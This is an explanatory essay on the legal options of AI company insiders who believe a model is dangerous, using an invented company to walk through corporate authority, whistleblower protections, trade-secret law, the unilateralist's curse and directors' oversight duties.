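# When AI company insiders think a system is dangerous: the right to disclose it, the power to disable it, and duties to investors

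## Who decides inside an AI company, and what someone who disagrees can do

AI companies employ people to judge whether a new system is safe enough to train further, use or release. Sometimes one of them concludes that a system could do great harm, and the company goes ahead anyway. Company law, employment law and the company's own procedures then determine what that person may do. The same applies to any other insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor, executive or director.

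Such disagreements became public in September 2026, when a researcher at Anthropic resigned over the dangers of AI. According to The Irish Times, staff at AI companies then urged their top executives to pause development. Many of those executives agree that AI poses risks, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to offer shares to the public within a year.

### An invented case

Suppose that Larkfield, an AI company, has finished training a new model and plans to release it in three weeks. Larkfield is a Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco and yearly revenue of $2 billion. In Larkfield's own tests, the model gave people with no laboratory training useful help towards making a biological weapon. The safety lead, who ran the tests, estimates a 5 per cent chance that the release will contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people. The chief executive's estimate is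 about the same. A consultant the board hired puts the chance far below 1 per cent, because the model's safeguards blocked most of the dangerous requests.

A competitor will probably release a similar model within months, and Larkfield's next round of investment depends on the launch. The seven directors vote five to two to release, with the chief executive in the minority. No law forbids the release. About thirty people have seen the test results. The safety lead owns shares worth $2 million, expects another $1 million worth if she stays, and has signed a confidentiality agreement. She also has a password she could use to shut down the servers that run the model.

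### The chain of authority

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), and the officers direct the employees. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs its management, so stockholders have no vote on whether to train or release a particular model. But the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. A company can change this arrangement in its certificate of incorporation, the document that founds it, for instance by letting only one class of stock elect some of the directors.

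The board can approve or forbid a training run, a release or a shutdown. It normally acts by majority vote, so the two dissenters at Larkfield cannot block the launch. It can also delegate most of its powers to a committee of directors, so it could give a safety committee the power to hold back a release.

Officers have whatever duties the bylaws or the board give them. The chief executive usually decides which training runs start, when a model is ready and whether to take a faulty one offline, unless the board decides otherwise. Before the directors voted, Larkfield's chief executive could have postponed the launch for more tests. Now he can carry out their decision, resign or ask them to reconsider. If he stalls, they can dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though over a different kind of dispute, and he was back within days.

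Safety staff mostly advise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also bars the company from deploying a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A rule like that would not settle the dispute at Larkfield, where people disagree about how large the risk is and how much of it to accept. Employees at OpenAI can also alert its incident response teams, which investigate and contain problems.

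Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) is a comparable document. In April 2026 the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. That freedom belongs to the company, so an employee who wants a pause still has to persuade whoever makes the decision on its behalf.

### Duties, contracts and shares

Directors and officers owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care (informing themselves and deliberating before they decide) and loyalty (putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own). Larkfield's chief executive owes this duty in full. The safety lead owes it too if she is an officer. If she is an ordinary employee, she owes her employer a narrower duty of loyalty, and her contracts matter more.

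Two kinds of contract can limit what an insider tells others. A confidentiality agreement prohibits revealing the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits criticising the company, and can cover opinions and facts that are already public. Trade secret law applies even without a contract. It protects information that has economic value because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Training methods usually qualify, and detailed test results may.

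Much of the pay at AI companies comes as equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Equity usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years, and someone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. Even vested equity has sometimes been at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 because he would not sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

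A disclosure is protected if the law forbids an employer from punishing the person who made it. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. The protection is usually a right to sue after being punished, so someone with a good claim may still be out of work for a long time.

### What an insider can do

The possible acts run from mild to severe, though people combine them: a public resignation is also a warning.

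1. Object internally. The safety lead can write to the chief executive, ask to address the board or use an internal channel, a company procedure for reporting concerns such as a hotline. She needs nobody's permission, and she risks her standing and perhaps her job. A written objection also bears on the directors' legal position. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or from carefully chosen experts. Larkfield's directors can point to their consultant, but with her memorandum in front of them they would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned them.

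2. Refuse to take part. She can decline to sign the safety report or to prepare the launch. She needs no permission to refuse, but she does need her employer's tolerance to stay. Most American employees work "at will", which means that the employer may dismiss them for any reason that the law does not forbid.

3. Resign. This too needs no permission. She gives up her salary, her unvested shares and her influence over the next decision, and her confidentiality agreement continues to bind her.

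4. Report to an authority, such as California's attorney general or a federal agency. She does not need the company's permission if the law protects the report. If it falls outside the protection, she risks dismissal and a lawsuit over the information she passed on.

5. Tell outside evaluators or the public. Outside evaluators are organisations that test AI systems and examine developers' safety practices. She needs the company's permission to share anything confidential, and without it she risks her job and a lawsuit for breach of contract or disclosure of trade secrets. Even people who work with evaluators as part of their job can find the limits in dispute. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, one of whom attributed his dismissal to his contacts with outside safety organisations, while the company cited mishandling of sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired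 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

6. Disable the system, which means stopping it from running or preventing its training or release. She needs permission from the officers or the board, or else stop-work authority, a permission given in advance to halt an operation that seems unsafe. Without either she risks dismissal, a lawsuit and prosecution. It is a federal crime to send a command to a protected computer and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorization, in the words of the statute that GovInfo publishes. The offence turns on permission to cause the damage, so her valid password would probably not excuse her.

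Security measures may also prevent one person from acting alone. OpenAI lists approval by several people among its controls on access to unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

The chief executive's position differs most on the last act. Before the vote, he could have ordered a shutdown as part of his job. After it, the same order would defy the board, and he would risk being removed and sued for breaching his fiduciary duty.

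### Why AI strains ordinary whistleblower law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law, and releasing a dangerous model may break none. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a 2024 open letter. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal statute protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only those made by government employees. Private-sector workers have protections tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and these generally don't cover warnings about AI. Most states also protect only reports of violations, though New York is an exception.

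California changed its law in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which the act identifies by computing power, and it places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two effects. First, the act prohibits some conduct that was previously legal, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, and any employee may report such a violation. Second, it protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken the law. This second protection applies only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkfield's safety lead clearly qualifies.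 An engineer who came across her results might not, and contractors generally do not, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers.

The harm that insiders fear is also uncertain. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines such a risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition gives no figure for probability. The safety lead's 5 per cent may well be material and the consultant's much lower figure may not be. A court might have to decide whether the safety lead's belief was reasonable, though she does not have to be right. Even so, the Institute for Law & AI expects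 the high threshold to deter people from reporting, and contrasts it with New York's law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

The kind of harm matters as well as its size. Help with a biological weapon is on California's list of catastrophic risks, and so is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If the safety lead instead reported a fear that criminals would direct the model to attack a power grid, that danger would probably not be on the list, however many people might die.

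Finally, an outsider can judge the warning only with information that the company keeps secret. A bare statement that Larkfield's model is dangerous would persuade few people. The confidential test results might persuade them, but publishing those could show others how to misuse the model. Larkfield would have the same difficulty in rebutting her. California deals with this by protecting disclosure to a limited set of recipients. The text on FindLaw lists the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not included.

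The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would extend protection to contractors and to reports of dangers that break no law. It was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Six positions and three questions of fact

People who have thought about cases like Larkfield's take six main positions, and some hold more than one of them.

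1. The company should decide, and an insider who has lost the argument should accept the decision or leave.
2. Executives and directors may already put safety before profit under existing law, so they can hold back a dangerous model if they choose to.
3. Companies should adopt structures that rank safety above profit and give someone the power to enforce that ranking.
4. The law should protect insiders who take their concerns to the authorities, even when the company has done nothing illegal.
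5. Insiders should be free to warn the public, at least when the company and the authorities have failed to act.
6. Insiders should be able to stop a system that they believe to be dangerous.

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight a promise of confidentiality deserves. Much of it depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether internal channels work. If a warning like the safety lead's regularly reaches the board and changes its decisions, insiders have less need to report to outsiders. The second is how reliable insiders' warnings are and what they achieve, because a false alarm does little harm in a memorandum but a great deal when someone shuts down a working system. The third is what happens when safety action costs investors money. If investors can punish or replace the people who hold back a model, a chief executive's legal freedom to hold one back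 may matter little in practice.

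## The case for leaving the decision to the company

Under this position, the safety lead at Larkfield could present her 5 per cent estimate to the directors, argue against the launch for as long as they would listen, and resign once they had voted for it. She could not give the test results to outsiders or shut down the servers. Someone can hold this view without thinking that the directors have judged the model correctly. The case for it is that informed people at Larkfield disagree, somebody has to make the final decision, and the directors will answer for it.

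### Authority and accountability

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's corporation law gives the board authority over the launch, even if shareholders object. Delaware's Supreme Court, quoted in *West Palm Beach Firefighters Pension*, called it a "cardinal precept" that directors, rather than shareholders, manage the corporation. If Larkfield's shareholders cannot order the board to withhold a model, an employee has a weaker claim to do so. Courts also tend to respect the decisions of directors who act loyally and carefully, under the business judgment rule described in the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

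An employee's duties come largely from agency law, which governs people who act for someone else, known as the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Lawyers disagree about whether every employee owes an agent's full fiduciary duty. The Restatement and some courts treat all employees as agents, according to *Relationships of Trust* (2015), a law-review essay.

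Agents must obey the principal's lawful instructions, according to vLex's *Agency Actions*, a chapter of a legal handbook. LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*, a textbook, says they need not obey unethical ones either. Under the textbook's wording, the safety lead could probably refuse to prepare the launch without breaching her duty, but she would have no right to stop her colleagues from preparing it. Both works also say that an agent must tell the principal important facts that affect its interests. Writing to the directors is therefore part of her job, and hiding the test results from them would be a breach.

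Her duty of confidentiality is stricter. Under a passage of the Restatement quoted by Sophia, an online course provider, an agent may not use non-public information "for the agent's own purposes or for the benefit of another" without the principal's consent. Warning the public arguably uses the information for the benefit of others. Resigning would not free her from this duty, even if she had no confidentiality agreement, because a former agent still may not use confidential information learned on the job, as Saylor's open textbook explains.

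The rationale for these rules is that whoever makes the decision should be accountable for it. Stockholders can remove the directors if the launch goes badly, and injured people can sue the company. But if the safety lead publishes the results and someone uses them to get help with a weapon, nobody can vote her out, and she could not pay for the damage.

But the directors answer mainly to stockholders, who profit from the launch, while the people who might die in an attack have no vote. Stockholders also can't punish a decision they never heard about. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reports that the signatories of the 2024 open letter claimed AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and can't be relied on to share it voluntarily. Accountability is a good reason to leave the decision with the board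 only if somebody outside the board can find out what it decided and why.

### Security

Some of what insiders know would help attackers or rival states. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. An April 2026 letter to AI companies, published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), called weights an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party and asked how the companies vet staff and detect insider threats. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the defence secretary in October that a malicious insider could steal weights or plant backdoors in military software. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer who had stolen confidential AI information to benefit China-based businesses, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

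The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets a maximum of 15 years in prison for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. Other trade secret thefts carry up to 10 years, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. An insider who published a warning and made no money for anyone would probably lack the intent to benefit anyone economically, though Larkfield could still sue her.

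Congress may soon require more. Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would apply to companies that have or seek Defense Department contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights, as well as any known or suspected espionage, theft, exfiltration (copying data out of the company) or sabotage. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that presents an acute national security risk. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

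If Larkfield were such a contractor, it might have to report the safety lead for sabotage if she used her password to stop the servers, or report exfiltration if she copied the model's files to show an official. The 72-hour rule could also help her, because a broad reading might cover the test results themselves. Larkfield would then have to tell the Pentagon about the danger whether or not she did.

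A separate House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to its AI contractors on vetting, monitoring and detecting unusual behaviour. It includes no exception for people who report safety concerns. Monitoring that flags an employee for downloading test results would flag both a spy and someone preparing a report to the attorney general.

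The security argument against disclosure is strong for model weights and for methods of getting dangerous help from a model. The Google engineer's theft is a fair example of what the senators fear, but he was not trying to warn anyone. The argument is much weaker for facts such as the five-to-two vote or the existence of a 5 per cent estimate, which would embarrass Larkfield but be of little use to an attacker.

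### Frank debate

Safety research depends on people saying what they think before they are sure. The safety lead wrote down 5 per cent expecting colleagues to challenge it. If she had expected to see the figure in a newspaper, she might have given a range too wide to quote, or shared it only by word of mouth. After a leak, Larkfield might show the next results to five people instead of thirty, and one of the twenty-five left out might have found a mistake.

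Companies can also discourage frank speech. OpenAI dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak. He claimed that discussions like his with outside researchers were normal there, and dozens of former colleagues confirmed it, according to Zvi in *OpenAI #8*. Zvi thought that punishing such discussions would be much worse than allowing them. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals of October 2026 was similar to the one it gave for Aschenbrenner's. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, commented on accusations that the company had intimidated a small nonprofit, and began by saying that he was possibly risking his "whole career" (Fortune, 2025).

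These few contested cases don't show how much leaks or dismissals change what people say at work, but they do suggest that staff need to know what counts as a leak. If staff have to guess, the cautious ones will keep quiet with colleagues as well as with outsiders.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even honest and careful insiders may disclose too much when each of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought, as Austin did, that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

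Suppose that disclosing Larkfield's test results would do more harm than good, and that ten people could disclose them. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that disclosure would be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one discloses is about 40 per cent. With 100 people, that chance is over 99 per cent. About thirty people at Larkfield have seen the results, which makes the chance of disclosure 79 per cent.

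The table also includes two variations. In one, nobody can disclose unless a second person agrees. In the other, fear of punishment stops nine in ten people who would otherwise disclose by mistake.

| People who could disclose | Anyone can act alone | Two people must agree | Anyone can act alone, but fear stops nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 45% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% | 39% |

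Bostrom and colleagues use a more general model, in which each person estimates an action's value with some random error. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the action's true value is −1, four people are enough to bring that chance to about 50 per cent, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The same effect occurs at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

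The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can block something, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. If several people at Larkfield can each shut down the servers, the most alarmed of them decides for everyone. So the curse counts against unauthorised shutdowns as well as disclosures.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do this, including sharing evidence and reasoning first, which the thirty at Larkfield could do without telling any outsider. People can also require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a person should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error when two people could act, and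 1 standard deviation when four could.

Insiders can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, either by following an existing institution's rules or by voting. Voting works very well in the simple example, where the chance that at least six of the ten people wrongly favour disclosure is about three in a million. An insider who can't organise a vote can try to predict the result, though people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

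All of this depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If all ten people rely on the same faulty test, they will tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where they always make the same errors, the chance of a mistaken disclosure stays at 5 per cent however many people could act, and a vote doesn't reduce it. The same problem affects the board, because five directors who all trusted the same consultant have not made five independent judgements.

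The safety lead may also misread her colleagues' silence as agreement that disclosure would be a mistake. If twenty-nine people have seen the results and none has gone to the press, some may still agree with her but be afraid of losing their shares.

### Which group should decide?

The curse applies to companies as well as employees. Suppose five developers could each release a similar dangerous model, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Larkfield's board would then be in the safety lead's position, and the remedy would require it to give weight to what other developers think. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could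 discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that following existing institutions can mean following biased ones. The signatories of the 2024 letter thought this was true of AI companies, which they said have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The safety lead's own financial stake gives her a reason to keep quiet, so her warning is somewhat more credible than one from someone who stood to gain by it, though she could still be wrong.

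It is also unclear whether only the people able to act should have a vote. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought he shouldn't, so he seems to have violated the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the imagined vote might include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. This weakens the case for deferring to Larkfield's board, since the people who would be exposed to an attack might vote differently from shareholders.

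They also admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, which is the main objection raised in a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept unilateral action to a reasonable level. The second point applies to AI companies. Fear of punishment already prevents many mistaken disclosures, as the last column of the table shows, but it also prevents justified ones. When disclosure would do good, it helps that many people can disclose, because one of them will probably act even if others are too cautious.

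The curse is therefore a good reason for the safety lead to consult colleagues and doubt her first judgement, especially before taking an irreversible step. It is a weaker reason for her to accept the board's decision as final, because the directors are few and share much of their information and some of their interests.

### The exception in trade-secret law

Present law limits Larkfield's control over who learns its secrets. Since May 2016, the U.S. Code has given immunity from federal and state trade-secret law to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or an attorney "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal. The text of the amendment from the Senate Judiciary Committee shows that an earlier version of the law covered only reports to a government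 body with lawful authority over the violation. An insider no longer loses protection for picking the wrong agency.

Employers must include in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants either a notice of the immunity or a reference to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company can still sue someone it did not notify, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person.

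The exception is narrow. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, and it does not excuse breaking into files. It protects against trade-secret claims, so the safety lead would need another law to protect her job. Above all, she must suspect a violation of law. If she thinks the launch breaks Larkfield's published safety framework, she can suspect a violation of California's SB 53 and take the test results to the state's attorney general in confidence. If she thinks the launch is lawful but dangerous, the exception does not help her, and she would have to rely on California's separate protection for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk.

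## The case that executives may already put safety before profit

Larkfield's chief executive and directors are better placed than its safety lead, because they can hold back a model without revealing any secrets. Delaware law lets executives and directors delay a model for safety's sake if they honestly believe that the delay is good for the company, though it seldom requires them to. The common belief that a company has to pursue the largest possible profit, and that stockholders can sue an executive who doesn't, is mostly wrong.

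### The business judgment rule

When stockholders challenge a business decision, Delaware courts presume that the people who made it informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and acted in good faith. Unless the stockholders rebut that presumption, the court will uphold any decision that had a rational business purpose, however badly it turned out.

One way to rebut the business judgment rule's presumption is to show a breach of the duty of care, which requires gross negligence. In 1985, Delaware's Supreme Court found that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. A chief executive who delays a launch on a hunch therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one who studies the test results and asks for a second opinion.

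The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and also requires good faith. The Delaware judge Laster (2026) explained in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* that directors act in good faith when they believe their decision serves the best interests of the corporation and its stockholders. Directors who intentionally pursue some other goal act in bad faith whatever their reason, apparently even if it is noble. If Larkfield's chief executive thought a delay would hurt the company and ordered it purely to protect strangers, the business judgment rule might not protect him.

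The case shows how much discretion the rule gives people who act with the company in mind. Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in yearly revenue, was doing well under its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas. Three outside directors heard rumours that his allies were preparing an employee walkout and customer boycott. A similar protest in 2014 had cost the chain hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly bankrupted it. The directors suspended Demoulas and later dismissed him. Laster upheld both decisions, even though nobody could know whether another course would have turned out better. A board may therefore give up a reliable source of profit to avoid a danger it cannot prove. However, the danger at Market Basket was to the company itself, whereas the people most at risk from Larkfield's model are outside the company.

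Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2009 that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, but lawyers still debate how fully the business judgment rule protects officers. A cautious chief executive can avoid that uncertainty by asking the board to approve the delay.

### The oversight duty

The business judgment rule protects decisions that directors make, while the oversight duty covers cases where they made no decision because they had no system for learning about a problem or ignored what they learned.

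The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after its employees allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the stockholders' lawsuit against the directors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that informs them of legal violations, and he thought Caremark's directors had probably done so. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his approach ten years later. Matera (2026) explains in *Algorithmic Oversight* that directors can breach the duty by failing to set up a reasonable reporting system, or by consciously ignoring the system they have and the warnings it produces, which lawyers call red flags.

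Stockholders almost always lost such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill*, which arose after listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people in 2015. Blue Bell sold little besides ice cream, but its board had no food-safety committee and no procedure for managers to report on the subject. Board minutes recorded no discussion of food safety even while managers were receiving positive tests for listeria, according to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026). The directors argued that the company had followed federal food-safety rules and that managers had kept them informed about operations in general. Chief Justice Strine (2019) rejected that defence and let the claim proceed, because neither fact showed that the directors had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

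The Blue Bell case did not reach trial until February 2026. After the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still predicted the directors would probably win, though their testimony about how the board monitored risks had surprised the court.

Boeing's directors fared worse at an early stage of the litigation. Two of the company's 737 MAX aeroplanes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, let stockholders sue the directors because it found sufficient allegations that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's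 *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The directors' case settled, and Boeing received $237.5 million. Boeing also created a board committee on aerospace safety and agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, according to Zurn (2026) in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

### The officer's duty to tell the board

In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, that officers owe an oversight duty too. The defendant, David Fairhurst, had been McDonald's global head of personnel and was responsible for a "safe and respectful workplace", according to McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties*. Stockholders accused him of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court reasoned that a board depends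 on officers for relevant and timely information, so officers have to gather it and pass serious warnings upward.

McDermott Will & Schulte's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight* (2023) explains that how much an officer has to watch depends on the job. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, and a head of personnel mainly for personnel. If Larkfield's safety lead is an officer, dangerous test results are clearly within her area, and deliberately hiding them from the board would be a breach of her duty. The chief executive has the same duty, so he can't withhold information from the board, whether to speed up a launch or to slow one down.

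Courts have since let several claims of this kind proceed. Stockholders bring most oversight cases on a company's behalf, but the plaintiff need not always be a stockholder. In one case close to the safety lead's position, the plaintiff accused the chief executive and chief scientific officer of Teligent, a drug company, of failing to tell the board about known problems in complying with federal drug rules. The court refused to dismiss most of the case in September 2025, according to Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. In January 2026 the court also allowed a claim that the chief executive of eXp, an estate agency, had disloyally concealed reports of sexual assault, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*.

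### Why oversight claims usually fail

Courts have called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, a phrase that Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats. Stockholders have to show bad faith, and even reckless directors may have believed they were doing their jobs. Stockholders also normally have to ask the board to sue, because the claim belongs to the company. They can skip that step only if at least half of the directors couldn't consider the request impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of liability.

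Boeing's second oversight case shows how these requirements work. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing aeroplane at about 15,000 feet, and several people were hurt. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. For years the board had received reports about inexperienced workers, defective parts and poor record-keeping. Federal auditors later listed 97 alleged violations. The stockholders filled 95 pages with warnings from the board's papers, but the court dismissed their case in August 2026.

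Zurn, the judge in both Boeing cases, thought the reports showed that the board was paying attention to safety. Yim, Cohen and colleagues explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that a warning counts as a red flag only if directors saw it and it was so clear that ignoring it would amount to consciously disregarding their duty. The warning must also resemble what later went wrong. Once directors have a working system, how they respond to what they learn is generally a business decision.

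Larkfield's directors would have a good defence on this reasoning. They read the safety lead's results, hired a consultant, debated and voted. Her memorandum would even help them, as proof that the company's reporting system worked.

Her warning would carry more weight if it concerned a violation of the law. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, the Court of Chancery treated a former executive's complaint as a red flag, which courts had been reluctant to do. The directors had responded to the warnings they received, but they took a year and a half to end an illegal practice while they planned how to replace the revenue. Yim and colleagues contrast this with the Boeing case, where the judge saw no sign that the board had deliberately broken the law. If Larkfield's directors knew that the launch violated California's SB 53 and went ahead to close the investment round, they would look much more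 like the directors of Regions Bank.

Directors still have reason to worry about these lawsuits. A claim against the directors of Cencora, a drug distributor, over suspicious opioid shipments settled for $111 million, and one against Meta's leaders over a data scandal for $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). But the money in such cases goes to the company, so the victims of an attack that used Larkfield's model would need a different kind of lawsuit.

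### Dangers that break no law

Blue Bell made a regulated food and Boeing a regulated aeroplane, so a safety failure at either company was likely to involve a violation of the law. Larkfield's launch may not involve one. Zurn's 2026 wording still leaves some room for a claim, since a red flag can show that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". A lawful release that led to thousands of deaths would surely be a trauma for Larkfield.

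Judges have been unwilling to go that far. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because judging financial risk was part of their business. In 2022 it dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to break into customers' systems. The directors had done little about cybersecurity, but the stockholders had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith. SolarWinds is the closer comparison with Larkfield because both involve criminals using a company's product to harm others.

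The 2026 Boeing ruling draws a similar line. According to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, directors may use their judgment about business risks but have no discretion to disobey clear legal obligations. The oversight duty is therefore a weak tool against a board that knowingly accepts a lawful danger, though it is more useful against one that never asks what its company's models can do.

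No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) describes a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that accuses Alphabet's directors of ignoring red flags about AI. The suit concerns allegedly illegal training on people's creative works, images and voiceprints, so it will not settle what duties directors have when a model is lawful but dangerous.

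In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Columbia Law School, 2026), Matera expects the legal standard to stay the same but argues that AI changes the evidence of good faith, because automated systems increasingly determine which risks reach human managers. Regulation could have a larger effect. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* notes that regulation in other fields gives directors a minimum standard to meet, while AI rules remain fragmented. California's SB 53 has begun to supply such a minimum. If a large developer's board ignored reports that the company was breaking its own safety framework, the board would now be ignoring a violation of the law.

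### How far executives may favour outsiders

The best-known statement that companies exist for their stockholders comes from a 1919 decision of Michigan's Supreme Court. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although his company had a huge surplus, saying that he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court ordered Ford to pay about $19 million in dividends, reasoning that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. Ford had hurt his case mainly by presenting his plans as philanthropy. The court still let him build the new factory he wanted, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

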